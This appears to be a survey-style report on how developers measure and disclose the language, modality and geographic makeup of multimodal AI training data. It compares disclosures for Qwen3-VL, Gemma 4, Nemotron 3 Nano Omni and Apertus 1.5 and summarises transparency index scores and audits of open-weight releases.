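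Many developers set the weights by temperature sampling, which raises each language's size to the power 1/τ and divides by the sum of the results for all languages. With τ = 1, the shares match the corpus, and higher values make them more equal. With τ = 2, the developer takes square roots, so the example's 36, 15 and 9 billion tokens become 6, 3.87 and 3. English then makes up 46.6% of training, Chinese 30.1% and Hindi 23.3%. The correction can be much larger in real corpora. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers for languages of Southeast Asia, sampling by word count would have given English 94.3% of the training data.

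Another method divides training more evenly among languages but limits how many times each language's data can repeat. For one model in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), the researchers used one pass over the Swedish and Persian data, about 1.8 for Finnish, 4.5 for Estonian, and six for every other language. Repetition can also vary within a language. Penedo and colleagues repeat some documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies the crawl contained and how well documents with that many copies passed the quality filters. A single weight per language doesn't capture this variation, so the developer has to count what the training program loads.

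*NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) makes a similar distinction between planned and observed shares. The paper describes a family of open-weight models for searching text and document images, and gives a sampling weight for every text source. German web pages have a weight of 2.19%, German PDF files 1.46% and German Wikipedia 0.73%, for a total of 4.4% of the text stream. Text-only data supplies 55% of all input tokens, so German text should make up about 2.4% of them. Lac and Wu warn that the weights are settings, not measured shares of tokens or documents. The estimate also leaves out any German in the image data.

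Wang and colleagues' results suggest that developers should report the amount of distinct data as well as the total including repeats. The model in the example is trained on 27 billion Hindi tokens, but only 9 billion of them are distinct. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* that repeating images or audio more than twice brought hardly any benefit. Training on the same hour of Swahili speech ten times is therefore much less useful than training on ten different hours.

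### Counting images, speech and video separately

Tokens are a poor common unit across modalities. Khandelwal and colleagues' audio tokenizer produces 40 tokens per second, so an hour of speech becomes 144,000 tokens, while its transcript at 150 words a minute would have only 9,000 words. Lac and Wu's models divide images into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 squares, and one with twice the width and height becomes 4,096. A token total across modalities would therefore depend heavily on audio settings and image resolution. It's clearer to report the number of images and the hours of speech, with token counts as a supplement.

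Languages can also rank differently by modality. In Khan and colleagues' corpus of web pages, Tamil has more text tokens than Bengali (4.13 billion versus 2.93 billion) but fewer images (23.4 million versus 27.6 million).

For each image, the developer should record the language of the caption, the language of any text in the picture, and the place the image came from. These often differ, as when a photo of a Delhi street has an English caption and a Hindi shop sign. The developer should identify the caption's language from the caption itself, not from the surrounding page. Khan and colleagues collected 44 million captioned images from pages in Indian languages, and about a quarter of the captions were in English. Captions are also short, which makes their language harder to classify. Those in this collection averaged between 13 and 22 tokens, depending on the language.

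To measure which languages appear in images, the developer runs character-recognition software and then a language classifier on the extracted text. Images without text need a separate category, or they will distort the percentages. Since the software may miss text in scripts it reads badly, people should check a sample of the images in which it found no text.

For speech, the developer removes silence and music, divides the recordings into short segments, and runs a spoken-language classifier on each one. The segments need to be short because a radio host may switch between Swahili and English within a programme. Titles and subtitles are easier to process but less reliable, since a Hindi film may have an English title and English subtitles. False positives are a problem for rare spoken languages, as they are for rare written ones. Language also doesn't show where a recording comes from,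 since an hour of French may come from Senegal or Quebec.

A video needs all these measurements. A cooking video from Mombasa might have Swahili speech, English subtitles and a packet with Arabic writing. Hours are a better unit than frames, because the number of frames depends on how often the developer samples the video. The developer should also report how much of the video has no speech, since counting that portion under the language of the title would inflate that language's share.

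### What re-captioning changes

Replacing alt text with machine-written captions changes some of these counts but not others. PixelProse, one of the datasets in NeoMME's training mix, pairs web images with captions written by Google's Gemini. If the new captions are all in English, a count of caption languages will show only English, whatever languages the alt text was in, while any count based on the images alone will stay the same.

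| Measure | With the original alt text | With machine-written English captions |
|---|---|---|
| Captions in English | 60% | 100% |
| Captions in Chinese | 30% | 0% |
| Captions in Hindi | 10% | 0% |
| Images with Hindi text in them | 4% | 4% |
| Images from India | 12% | 12% |

Reporting only caption languages would make this collection look entirely English, although more than a million of its images come from India. Reporting only where the images come from would hide that the model no longer learns from any Hindi captions. If training used each image's original and new captions equally often, 5% of the captions used would be in Hindi.

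Re-captioning can also remove cultural detail. Alt text might name a festival and a town, such as Chhath Puja in Patna, while a captioning model might write only that people are standing in a river with baskets of fruit. The picture still comes from India, but a search of the captions for Indian names would no longer find it.

### Estimating where the content came from

The language of a text is a weak guide to the countries, communities and kinds of publisher its content came from. Penedo and colleagues' corpus covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 1,320 of them more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. So a model may learn from a fair amount of text in a small language without learning much about its speakers' lives.

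A developer has to define origin before measuring it. If a French agency publishes a Kenyan photographer's picture of a market in Uganda, the picture's origin could be France, Kenya or Uganda. The common proxies (indirect measures) for origin differ in whether they capture the publisher, the photographer or the place shown.

The country code in a web address, such as .in for India or .ke for Kenya, is the easiest proxy to use. It works fairly well for local newspapers and government sites. But .com and .org addresses don't identify a country, and many technology companies choose .ai or .io for the look of the letters, although these codes belong to Anguilla and the British Indian Ocean Territory. For images, the developer should use the address of the page, because the file is often stored on another company's server. Even then, an Indian shop's website may show stock photos from Europe.

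Geotags, the coordinates that a phone or camera stores with a photo, are the most direct evidence of where it was taken. But many websites delete them to protect privacy, and the photos that keep them are probably not typical of the rest. Geotags also don't show whether the photographer was a local or a tourist, a concern Pouget and colleagues raised about one test.

Geolocation models estimate a photo's location from clues such as buildings, plants and road signs. A developer can run them on any image, but a close-up of a cup or a plain wall contains few clues. The models learn from photos with known locations, so they are likely to be least accurate for countries with few such photos, which are often the countries of most interest. As with rare languages, false positives can outnumber correct labels when few photos come from a country. If 1,000 of a million photos came from Chad and the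 model had the same error rates as the classifier in the earlier example, about two-thirds of the photos it labelled as Chadian would come from elsewhere.

Captions are another option. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analysed captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three large image datasets and found large differences between countries. Captions are easy to search in bulk, but people are more likely to name a country when they are visiting it or writing for foreigners. Someone in Nairobi may caption a photo "our new house", while a tourist may write "house in Kenya", so this method probably favours the outsider's view.

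The publisher's country is useful for questions about rights and control of the content, but less useful for finding out whose life the content shows, since international agencies and video platforms carry material from around the world. Longpre and colleagues' audit of public datasets had the same limitation. The kind of publisher also matters. News sites supply 76% of Khan and colleagues' corpus, so it mostly shows India as its news media present it.

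For captions and post-training data, a developer may report the annotators' nationality, which contractors can easily record. Nationality helps show who wrote or judged the answers, but not where those people live, which languages they use every day, or where the images came from. Annotators also follow instructions, so a Kenyan who applies an American company's rules on politeness may approve answers that sound American.

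Because these proxies fail in different ways, a developer can draw a random sample of images and ask people who know the regions to check all the available clues. The developer can also compare their findings with each automatic count to see how far to trust it. Some images will have no identifiable origin, and the developer should report them as unknown instead of dividing them among the countries already identified. If 20 out of 1,000 images came from Kenya, the estimate would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 1.3% to 3.1%. Estimates for rarer countries require larger samples. Checking extra images from .ke sites or with Swahili captions would help estimate how many of those are Kenyan, but it would miss Kenyan images on .com sites with English captions.

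## What recent releases say about their data

Developers describe training data mainly in technical reports, which are their own papers on how they built a model and how well it performs, and in model cards, which are shorter pages that accompany the weights. Some developers list datasets and token counts, while others write a single sentence about the data.

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (2025), Google's Gemma 4 (2026) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (2026) show how much disclosure varies among commercial releases. The fourth model, Apertus 1.5, comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Its licence lets businesses use it, but its makers are public institutions that set out to release everything. All four models accept images and answer in text.

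Anyone can download the weights of Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, under Amazon's own licence, but the model falls outside this group because it is not multimodal. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German news article, reports that it processes only text. Amazon tags the model as English on Hugging Face. The launch announcement by Amazon (2026) mainly covers test results, speed and cost, but it mentions that the company keeps the data for some of its own tests out of training.

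The table draws on Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA's model card *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16*, and the Apertus report *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026). "Not found" means not found in the documents read, chiefly the model card and each report's sections on training data.

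| Question | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA's own, commercial use allowed | Apache 2.0 |
| Inputs | Text, images, video | Text and images; audio in three of five sizes | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio |
| Amount of data | About 2.2 trillion tokens, with no full split by modality | Not found | 717 billion tokens in the card, 467 billion in the report, both with breakdowns | About 4 trillion added tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, with breakdowns |
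| Named sources | Common Crawl for PDFs, and some public image datasets | Not found | About 90 datasets, out of 1,395 entries | Every dataset, with version and licence |
| Languages supported | For text in images, 10 from the previous model and 29 new ones | No general list found; speech tests in 12 | English only | No list found |
| Languages in the data | Mainly Chinese and English, with others | Not found | "Primarily" English, with some Chinese and multilingual speech | More than 1,000 in the earlier text training |
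| Share of each language | Not found | Not found | Not found | No table found, but readers can count it in the data |
| Language of captions and speech | Web image-text pairs mainly Chinese and English; no speech | Not found | No separate figures found | Named speech datasets; no caption figures found |
| Geographic origin of images | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Models that made synthetic data | Three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and some unnamed models | Not found | More than 20, listed by dataset | Qwen3-TTS for speech; open-weight models for captions |

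### How much data the developers report

Google gives the least information about quantity. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the pre-training data in one sentence, as a large and diverse collection that includes web documents, code, images and, for three of the models, audio, with a cutoff date of January 2025. It gives much more detail about hardware. For example, Google used 10,240 chips to train the largest model and compressed the smaller models' audio encoder to 87 megabytes.

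Google had published more about the previous generation, Gemma 3. Its 2025 report gave training totals ranging from 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model to 14 trillion for the largest. Google describes Gemma 4's pre-training as similar, but those totals may not apply to it because Gemma 3 did not take audio and the model sizes have changed.

Alibaba reports a token budget for each of Qwen3-VL's four pre-training stages. The first used 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text in images to train only the connection between the vision encoder and the language model. The second and third each trained the whole model on about 1 trillion tokens. The last used 100 billion, mostly to prepare the model for long videos and documents.

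The budgets for the last three stages combine image and video data with plain text. Alibaba says it raised the share of plain text in the third stage, but gives no percentage for either large stage. Images and video would account for about 1.4 trillion of those two stages' tokens if text made up 30%, but only 0.6 trillion if it made up 70%. The totals also leave out the earlier training of the Qwen3 language model and of the vision encoder, which Alibaba adapted from Google's SigLIP 2.

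NVIDIA breaks its total down by modality. The shares below follow from the sample and token counts in the model card.

| Type of example in Nemotron's data | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text with audio | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Text with images | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Text with video | 4.5% | 33.4% |
| Text with video and audio | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| Text only | 0.2% | 0.1% |

NVIDIA publishes both sample and token counts for this collection. Most of the samples are audio, but more than half of the tokens are video. The card is much less precise about duration, giving a range of 10,000 to 1 million hours each for audio and video.

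NVIDIA built the model on Nemotron 3 Nano, a finished language model with its own training data, and added separately trained encoders for images and sound. The 717 billion tokens cover only the training that came afterwards, so the small share of plain text among them does not mean that the model learned from little text.

NVIDIA's two documents also give different totals. A table in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* lists seven fine-tuning stages that total 434.1 million samples and 466.9 billion tokens, including repeats. The model card lists fewer samples, 354.6 million, but many more tokens. Counting repeats could explain the report's higher sample count, but it would also raise the token count. Neither document explains the difference, although they seem to describe the same training. The card's figure of about 127 billion tokens for training the encoders and adapters matches the total for the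 report's three stages of that kind.

The figures for plain text also differ. The card lists just under 1 billion tokens, while the report lists 3.5 billion in a single stage. An auditor could use either document to show that the data contains a great deal of video, but would have to ask NVIDIA before quoting an exact total.

Xu and colleagues built Apertus 1.5 from Apertus 1.0, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version on roughly 4 trillion more tokens, about 60% of them text, and the 70-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion more, about 55% of them text. Images and audio made up the rest. Appendices list the number of samples and tokens from each dataset at each stage. In the smaller model's second stage, for example, image data supplied about 850 billion tokens. Qwen3-VL's second stage was similar in overall size, but Alibaba reports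 only the total.

### Which sources they name

The developers are often least specific about their largest sources. Alibaba collected image-text pairs from the web and illustrated documents from recent Chinese and English websites, but it does not name any of the sites. It is more specific about some smaller collections, including 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl, divided equally among ten document types, and public image datasets such as COCO, Objects365 and OpenImages.

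Some of the unnamed material is of commercial interest. Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL on more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises and 4 million internal documents, but a textbook publisher can't tell whether its own exercises were included.

NVIDIA identifies more of its data, but still less than half. The model card divides the main datasets into public and private. Four public datasets, including the video collection MiraData and two labelled only as YouTube, make up about 76% of the public samples. The card also names two speech datasets, Granary and SIFT-50M, which together make up 15.8% of the private samples. Based on the size the card gives for these two, the private collections contain roughly 290 million samples, most of them in datasets that these lists do not name.

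The model card also lists 2 million samples under "YouTube Video" and another 1.2 million under "YouTube Video and Audio", but it does not specify which channels they came from or under what permission. NVIDIA has publicly released about 6.9 million training samples, around 2% of the model card's total.

Apertus has the fullest account of sources. Xu and colleagues maintain a public inventory of its image and audio datasets that lists each one's exact version, download script, processing steps, licence filters and training stages. A second inventory lists versions and licences for all modalities, including text. Photographers could follow the links to a dataset and search it for their pictures. They couldn't do this for the whole corpus with any of the three commercial accounts.

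Rebuilding the data would still be difficult. Several of the image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the images are no longer online. Downloading the rest caused so much traffic that the supercomputing centre risked having its shared IP address blocked. One dataset, MINT-1T, takes up about 700 terabytes before filtering. A small organisation could read the inventory and examine a sample, but probably could not repeat the full download.

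The team also documents filtering decisions that affected the content, which a list of sources alone would not reveal. It removed duplicate images by comparing short digital fingerprints of them, then found that different pages with the same layout could have the same fingerprint. The filter had been discarding useful examples for learning to read documents, so the team turned it off for later datasets of that kind.

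### The models that wrote part of the data

In its model card, NVIDIA gives an unusually complete list of the models it used to make synthetic data. The list covers 85 datasets and includes models that wrote captions, questions, answers or reasoning, as well as models that filtered the results. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B relabelled 2.6 million samples from OpenImages, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 helped produce 879,000 samples about operating computers, and NVIDIA's own Magpie turned text into speech. The list also includes models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Microsoft.

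The summary at the top of the same card lists only five models that helped "improve" Nemotron, four from Alibaba and one from OpenAI. It omits more than a dozen others that appear in the long list. The rows of that list add up to only 22.9 million samples, or 55% of the 41.5 million that NVIDIA describes as its own synthetic data.

These names let a reader trace influences from one model to the next. Qwen3-VL, which relabeled images for Nemotron, was itself trained on rewritten captions. Alibaba had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B to write them by expanding the original text accompanying web images. If those captions were vague, Qwen3-VL may have picked up the same vagueness and passed it on to Nemotron. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but without the names, outsiders would have no reason to check.

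Alibaba's account is less complete. The company identifies three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL that rewrote captions and extracted text from books and documents, but refers to other tools only as "in-house captioning models" or "a strong reasoning model". It says no human annotators worked on its 30 million examples of text in real images. Specialised text-reading models drafted each answer, and Qwen2.5-VL refined it. If both the specialised models and Qwen2.5-VL read a script badly, errors in that script could easily have remained.

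Synthetic speech raises a similar problem because it leaves out languages that the available software can't speak. In the Apertus report, Xu and colleagues describe using Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS to read out the user's side of roughly 640,000 written conversations. They removed 6,141 conversations, about 1% of the total, because the speech pipeline did not support their languages.

The same team kept the original image captions it judged informative and replaced those that were missing, repetitive or uninformative. It warns that the new captions can contain factual errors. Keeping the originals should preserve some of the cultural detail that re-captioning can remove.

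### Supported, present and proportionate languages

Developers can make three different claims about a language in these documents. They can say that they support it, meaning that they expect the model to work in it; that the training data includes it, even if only in a few examples; or that it makes up a given share of the data, counted in a stated unit. People often read the first claim as evidence for the other two.

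Qwen3-VL's figure of 39 languages for reading text in images combines a claim about support with a claim about training data. The previous model, Qwen2.5-VL, supported 10 languages besides Chinese and English, and Alibaba added training data in 29 more for Qwen3-VL.

For the expansion, Alibaba generated about 30 million synthetic examples and collected more than 1 million real images, but it does not break down either figure by language. The average for the 29 new languages is about a million synthetic examples and at least 34,000 real images each. The real images are unlikely to be evenly divided, since some languages are much more common on the web, and the number per language could range from a few hundred to several hundred thousand.

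The figure is still useful to a company that wants to read printed signs or forms in one of these languages, because it shows that Alibaba prepared training data for the task. But most of that data was synthetic. If software produced it by drawing text onto backgrounds, as is common, it may look quite different from a creased form filled in by hand and photographed in poor light.

The company can also learn little from the 39-language figure about anything other than reading. A model might correctly copy out a Swahili form but answer a Swahili question about it in English, much as Pikabea and colleagues' model did with German requests. The figure doesn't establish that the model was trained on photographs from places where people speak these languages, or on captions written in them. Most of Qwen3-VL's captioned web images came with Chinese or English text.

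Other parts of the training also emphasized Chinese and English. Alibaba translated its exercises between the two, and describes them as the primary languages of its 1.2 million fine-tuning examples, with "a diverse set of multilingual samples" added. This description doesn't give the share of examples in other languages, which could be 2% or 30%.

Nemotron, by contrast, supports fewer languages than its data contains. NVIDIA lists English as the only supported language and describes the data as primarily English, but its technical report mentions speech recordings in several languages and mathematics problems in both English and Chinese. NVIDIA says the underlying text model, Nemotron 3 Nano, supports English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Italian.

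A developer may reasonably support fewer languages than the data contains, either because it has not tested the others or because it found the results too weak to recommend. "English only" is a clear warning to buyers not to rely on the model in French, even though the underlying text model handles French and the multimodal version may retain some of that ability. Researchers would be wrong to treat the phrase as proof that the data contained no French.

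Meta drew this distinction more explicitly for Llama 4, which it released in 2025 with a model card and no technical report. The card lists 12 supported languages and states that pre-training included 200. Meta's announcement adds that more than 100 of these had over 1 billion tokens each. According to the card, Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two released models, was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, of which 1 billion is 0.0025%. Meta's statement therefore gives a minimum for those languages but almost no information about their actual shares.

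Language support can also depend on the modality. In the model card for Phi-4-multimodal, also from 2025, Microsoft lists 23 languages for text, eight for audio and only English for images. Japanese is on the text and audio lists but not the image list. If the card gave only one number for the whole model, a company that wanted to ask questions about pictures in Japanese could wrongly assume that the model supported this.

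The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives its clearest evidence about spoken languages in its results. Google tested its two smallest models on transcribing 12 languages, including Hindi and Arabic, and on translating speech from seven languages into English. Good scores would show that the models can do these tasks, but not how many hours of Hindi Google trained them on, because training on one language can improve a model's performance in another.

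None of the three main commercial accounts contains a table of language shares, and none was found in the part of the Apertus report on images and audio. But Apertus's datasets are public, so a researcher could measure the share of Swahili in them, for example, using the published token counts as weights. For the other three, the researcher would have to ask the developer.

### Where the images and recordings came from

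None of the four accounts breaks down its images by country. The closest information is often the language of the websites. Alibaba's use of Chinese and English sites suggests that most of the material was published for readers of those languages, but language is a weak guide to where an image comes from.

When Alibaba built a dataset of animals, landmarks, food and other things with names, it sampled prominent ones more often than obscure ones, which could affect how well less familiar places are represented. It wanted to give the model enough practice with common subjects while keeping a wide range. A dish known mainly in one region of Ethiopia would probably count as obscure, although Alibaba does not publish the sampling weights or explain how it measured prominence.

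Alibaba also removed duplicates by comparing the rewritten captions rather than the pictures, dropping examples whose captions meant nearly the same thing. It argues that this preserved visual variety, but that depends on the captions being specific. Photos of a Yoruba wedding and a Zulu wedding could both be captioned "guests in colourful traditional clothing", and the filter might then keep only one. Alibaba did look for sparsely covered types of image and add more of them, which may have offset some of the loss. It gives no figures for how any of this changed the content.

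Dataset names can provide some of the missing information. Apertus lists its speech sources, and a reader can look up what they contain. VoxPopuli consists of recordings from the European Parliament, largely of politicians and interpreters, and Multilingual LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks read by volunteers. Neither contains much everyday conversation. WenetSpeech, another source, is in Mandarin. Someone assessing how the model would handle a phone call in Swiss German can learn more from these three names than from a total number of hours.

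Readers can run the same kind of check on the part of NVIDIA's collection that comes from named datasets. The YouTube material is harder to identify.

Xu and colleagues used a small AI model to sort Apertus's images into categories such as documents, charts, medical images and general pictures. They found that general pictures dominated the early stages and that charts and diagrams became more common later. They also report a small amount of "geospatial" content, which means material such as satellite images and maps, not information about where the images came from. A similar analysis could estimate which countries the photographs show, though location models make errors. Because the data is public, an outside group could do this.

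## How to score a release's disclosure, and what scoring has found

Researchers compare many releases by scoring them against a fixed list of disclosures. A team at Stanford, MIT and Princeton has used the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) to score companies on their main models since 2023. In the 2025 edition, 20 of the 100 one-point indicators concern training data: 12 on how the company acquired it, 3 on how it processed it, and 5 on its properties, such as size and language.

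### Applying the language indicator

To earn the point for language composition, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1% of its text data, give each one's share to two significant figures, and briefly describe how it labelled the languages. Each share is a percentage of documents, and the developer can put text whose language it couldn't identify under "Unknown". The index team gives companies a sample answer with English at 80%, Spanish at 5.0%, French at 3.0%, Chinese at 2.0% and unknown text at 10%, labelled by a classifier trained on Wikipedia.

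IBM passed with its Granite models. The *IBM Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives the shares of 12 languages in the non-code data, from English at 80% and French at 2.3% down to Arabic at 0.19%, with 6.9% unknown. IBM used the language labels that came with some public datasets and ran one of two public classifiers on everything else. IBM adds that the percentages count documents before any sampling for the training mix, so they don't show how often the model was trained on each language.

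Meta's Llama 3.1 failed the same indicator when *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied it to the model's pre-training. Meta had described labelling text by language with a classifier covering 176 languages, and had reported a training mix of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but it gave no share for any single language. At most eight languages within the multilingual 8% could each have reached 1% of the mix, so Meta may have needed to publish only a few more numbers to pass. A year earlier, Meta had published enough about Llama 2 to earn the point.

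Disclosing only the number of training languages doesn't earn the point for language composition. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but the company didn't get this point. Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni wouldn't get it either, because their developers don't publish a table of language shares.

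### The 2025 company scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) asked 23 companies to report on their own disclosures, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, from public documents. The index leaves out the ten companies that declined or didn't reply, among them NVIDIA and Microsoft. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to their reports, and these changes raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

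The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. Among the five companies whose main model was open-weight, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

| Developer and model | Total score | Share of the 12 data acquisition points | Share of the 5 data property points |
|---|---|---|---|
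| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 17% | 20% |

Companies did worse on data properties than on any other large group of indicators, averaging 15%, and eight of the 13 earned none of the five points. AI21 Labs was one of the eight, although its total score of 66 was the third highest in the index, so a high total does not show that a company disclosed its training languages. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned one point, for data size. Writer, which sells closed models to businesses, earned two, and the second may have been for language. At least 11 of the 13 companies therefore failed the language indicator.

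The average fell from 58 in 2024, partly because the test became harder. Wan and colleagues replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Some companies also disclose less than before. AI21 Labs reported a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power.

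Companies that took part by writing their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. They could publish new information in those reports, although they may also have been more open to begin with. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing and other resources, only these companies earned a point. Some of the gap between IBM and Alibaba may therefore come from IBM's willingness to write its own report.

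### The audit of 41 releases

The index covers one model per company, so it can't show whether a company's disclosure improves from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman applied 24 of its indicators to 41 releases from 17 model families. They ended their search on 29 August 2026 and counted only information about pre-training. Of the 41 releases, 27 were open-weight and 14 were fully open.

| Disclosure | Open-weight entries that passed (of 27) | Fully open entries that passed (of 14) |
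|---|---|---|
| Training stages | 27 | 14 |
| Data size | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each processing step | 14 | 14 |
| Ways of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Language composition | 2 | 0 |
| Domain composition | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0 | 0 |

Domain composition means the shares of news, code, social media and other kinds of source. Two entries passed on language, Llama 2 and a combined entry for the first Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Both date from 2023, and none of the later releases in the audit passed on language.

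Developers of open-weight models usually said how much data they had used, but rarely what was in it. The fully open entries averaged 16.07 points out of 24, and the open-weight ones averaged 5.19. Some of that difference follows from the definitions, because access to a model's code and data puts it in the fully open group and also earns it points.

Documentation got worse more often than it improved from one release to the next. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points for its first language model to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Alibaba's Qwen dropped from 5 to 3 and then returned to 5, but its two new points were for naming the computing provider and the models it was derived from, not for disclosing more about the data.

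An unchanged total can also hide losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three. Its gains included the points for domain composition and web crawling, and it was the only one of the 41 entries to pass on web crawling. It lost the three points on computing power and the models it was derived from.

A release can lose a point even if the company deleted nothing, because Islam and Zaman credited an earlier description only where the developer said it still applied to the new model. A developer whose data was unchanged could have kept its points by adding a sentence to say so. Without that sentence, a reader can't assume the old description fits the new model.

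### Meta's disclosures from Llama 1 to Llama 4

The available information can change within one model family, as it does with Meta's Llama. The first three columns below come from Islam and Zaman. The Llama 4 column comes from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which covers post-training as well as pre-training, so its passes are not strictly comparable with those in the other columns.

| Disclosure | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 |
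|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of acquiring data | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Largest public datasets | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Web crawler and how sites can opt out | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Use of data from Meta's own products | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Processing (three indicators) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Data size | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Language composition | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
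| Domain composition | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

For Llama 1, Meta named seven data sources and their shares: 67% from Common Crawl, 15% from C4 (a filtered web corpus), 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from the research archive arXiv, and 2% from the question site Stack Exchange. A publisher could see that the data included books, and a researcher could collect similar data. The list still failed on domain composition, presumably because most of the data came from Common Crawl, which contains all kinds of websites.

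For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. The score fell from 10 to 6, with seven points lost and three gained, one of them for language composition. The score rose to 8 for Llama 3.1 because Meta explained its processing and computing hardware, but Meta lost the language point and still did not name its sources. The higher total therefore hides the fact that disclosure about languages got worse.

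With Llama 4, Meta disclosed more about data from its own services. It named public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI as sources, and explained how websites can block its crawler. It did not name its largest public datasets or describe how it processed the data. Meta also gave a minimum token count for more than 100 languages, but earned no point for it.

### Which models people download

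Average scores give a little-used model the same weight as a popular one. Longpre and colleagues weighted models by use and found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, open-weight models without such disclosure overtook for the first time models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

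Paid annotators collected details of the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, a sample of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. They recorded whether each model's training data was disclosed, which is a much easier standard to meet than giving the share of each language in the data.

Some of the fall comes from a change in what people download. Before late 2022, about three-quarters of downloads were of models that classify text and images or convert them into vectors. Those models averaged 217 million parameters, and many came from research groups that used well-known public datasets. People then moved to image generators and chat models, whose makers disclose less. Someone who picks a popular model is now much less likely to find out what data went into it, but these figures, unlike the Llama history, don't show that any particular developer became more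 secretive.

### What a pass or a fail can hide

Yes-or-no scoring can give partial disclosure the same zero as no disclosure. Llama 3.1 got a zero for languages, as did Mistral 7B, which earned only one of the audit's 24 points. Llama 3.1 also got a zero for computing power. Meta had published a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations but had not explained how it measured or estimated that number. A graded scale, like the one the AI Accountability Lab uses for companies' public summaries in the EU, can distinguish partial disclosure from none.

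A company can earn some points while telling readers very little. IBM earned three points on human-written training data by stating that it had acquired none, and a company can earn the point for what it pays for licensed data by saying that its contracts forbid disclosing the amount. These answers are honest and rule some things out, but a total score doesn't distinguish them from detailed disclosures.

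The language indicator's 1% threshold is a further weakness. If a corpus is 95% English and the other 5% is split evenly among 100 languages, the developer could pass by reporting only the English share and the labelling method. A company in Nairobi would learn nothing about the corpus's Swahili content. A developer that used Common Crawl unchanged could also leave out Hindi, which makes up only about 0.2% of it.

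Publishing the data doesn't earn the language point either. The first Apertus model failed, as did the other 13 fully open entries. The Apertus corpus is more useful than IBM's list of 12 languages to someone with the skills and computing power to count the languages in it, but a small company choosing a model this week would get more from the list. The indicator measures whether the developer has counted the languages, which is worth knowing, but a low score for a fully open model isn't evidence of secrecy.

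Scoring several models as one entry causes a different error. Islam and Zaman grouped Falcon's 7-, 40- and 180-billion-parameter models and gave the entry a point for each requirement that any of the three met. Its 10 points could therefore combine facts about different models, and a buyer of the smallest would have to check which points apply to that model.

The scorers also have to interpret the rules. In the index, two researchers working separately agreed on 89.4% of the scores. That is good, but two people guessing at random would agree about 52% of the time if each awarded points at the final average rate. Islam and Zaman had ChatGPT find the evidence and propose scores, then both checked every score. The second checker could see the first one's decisions, so Islam and Zaman could not calculate an independent rate of agreement.

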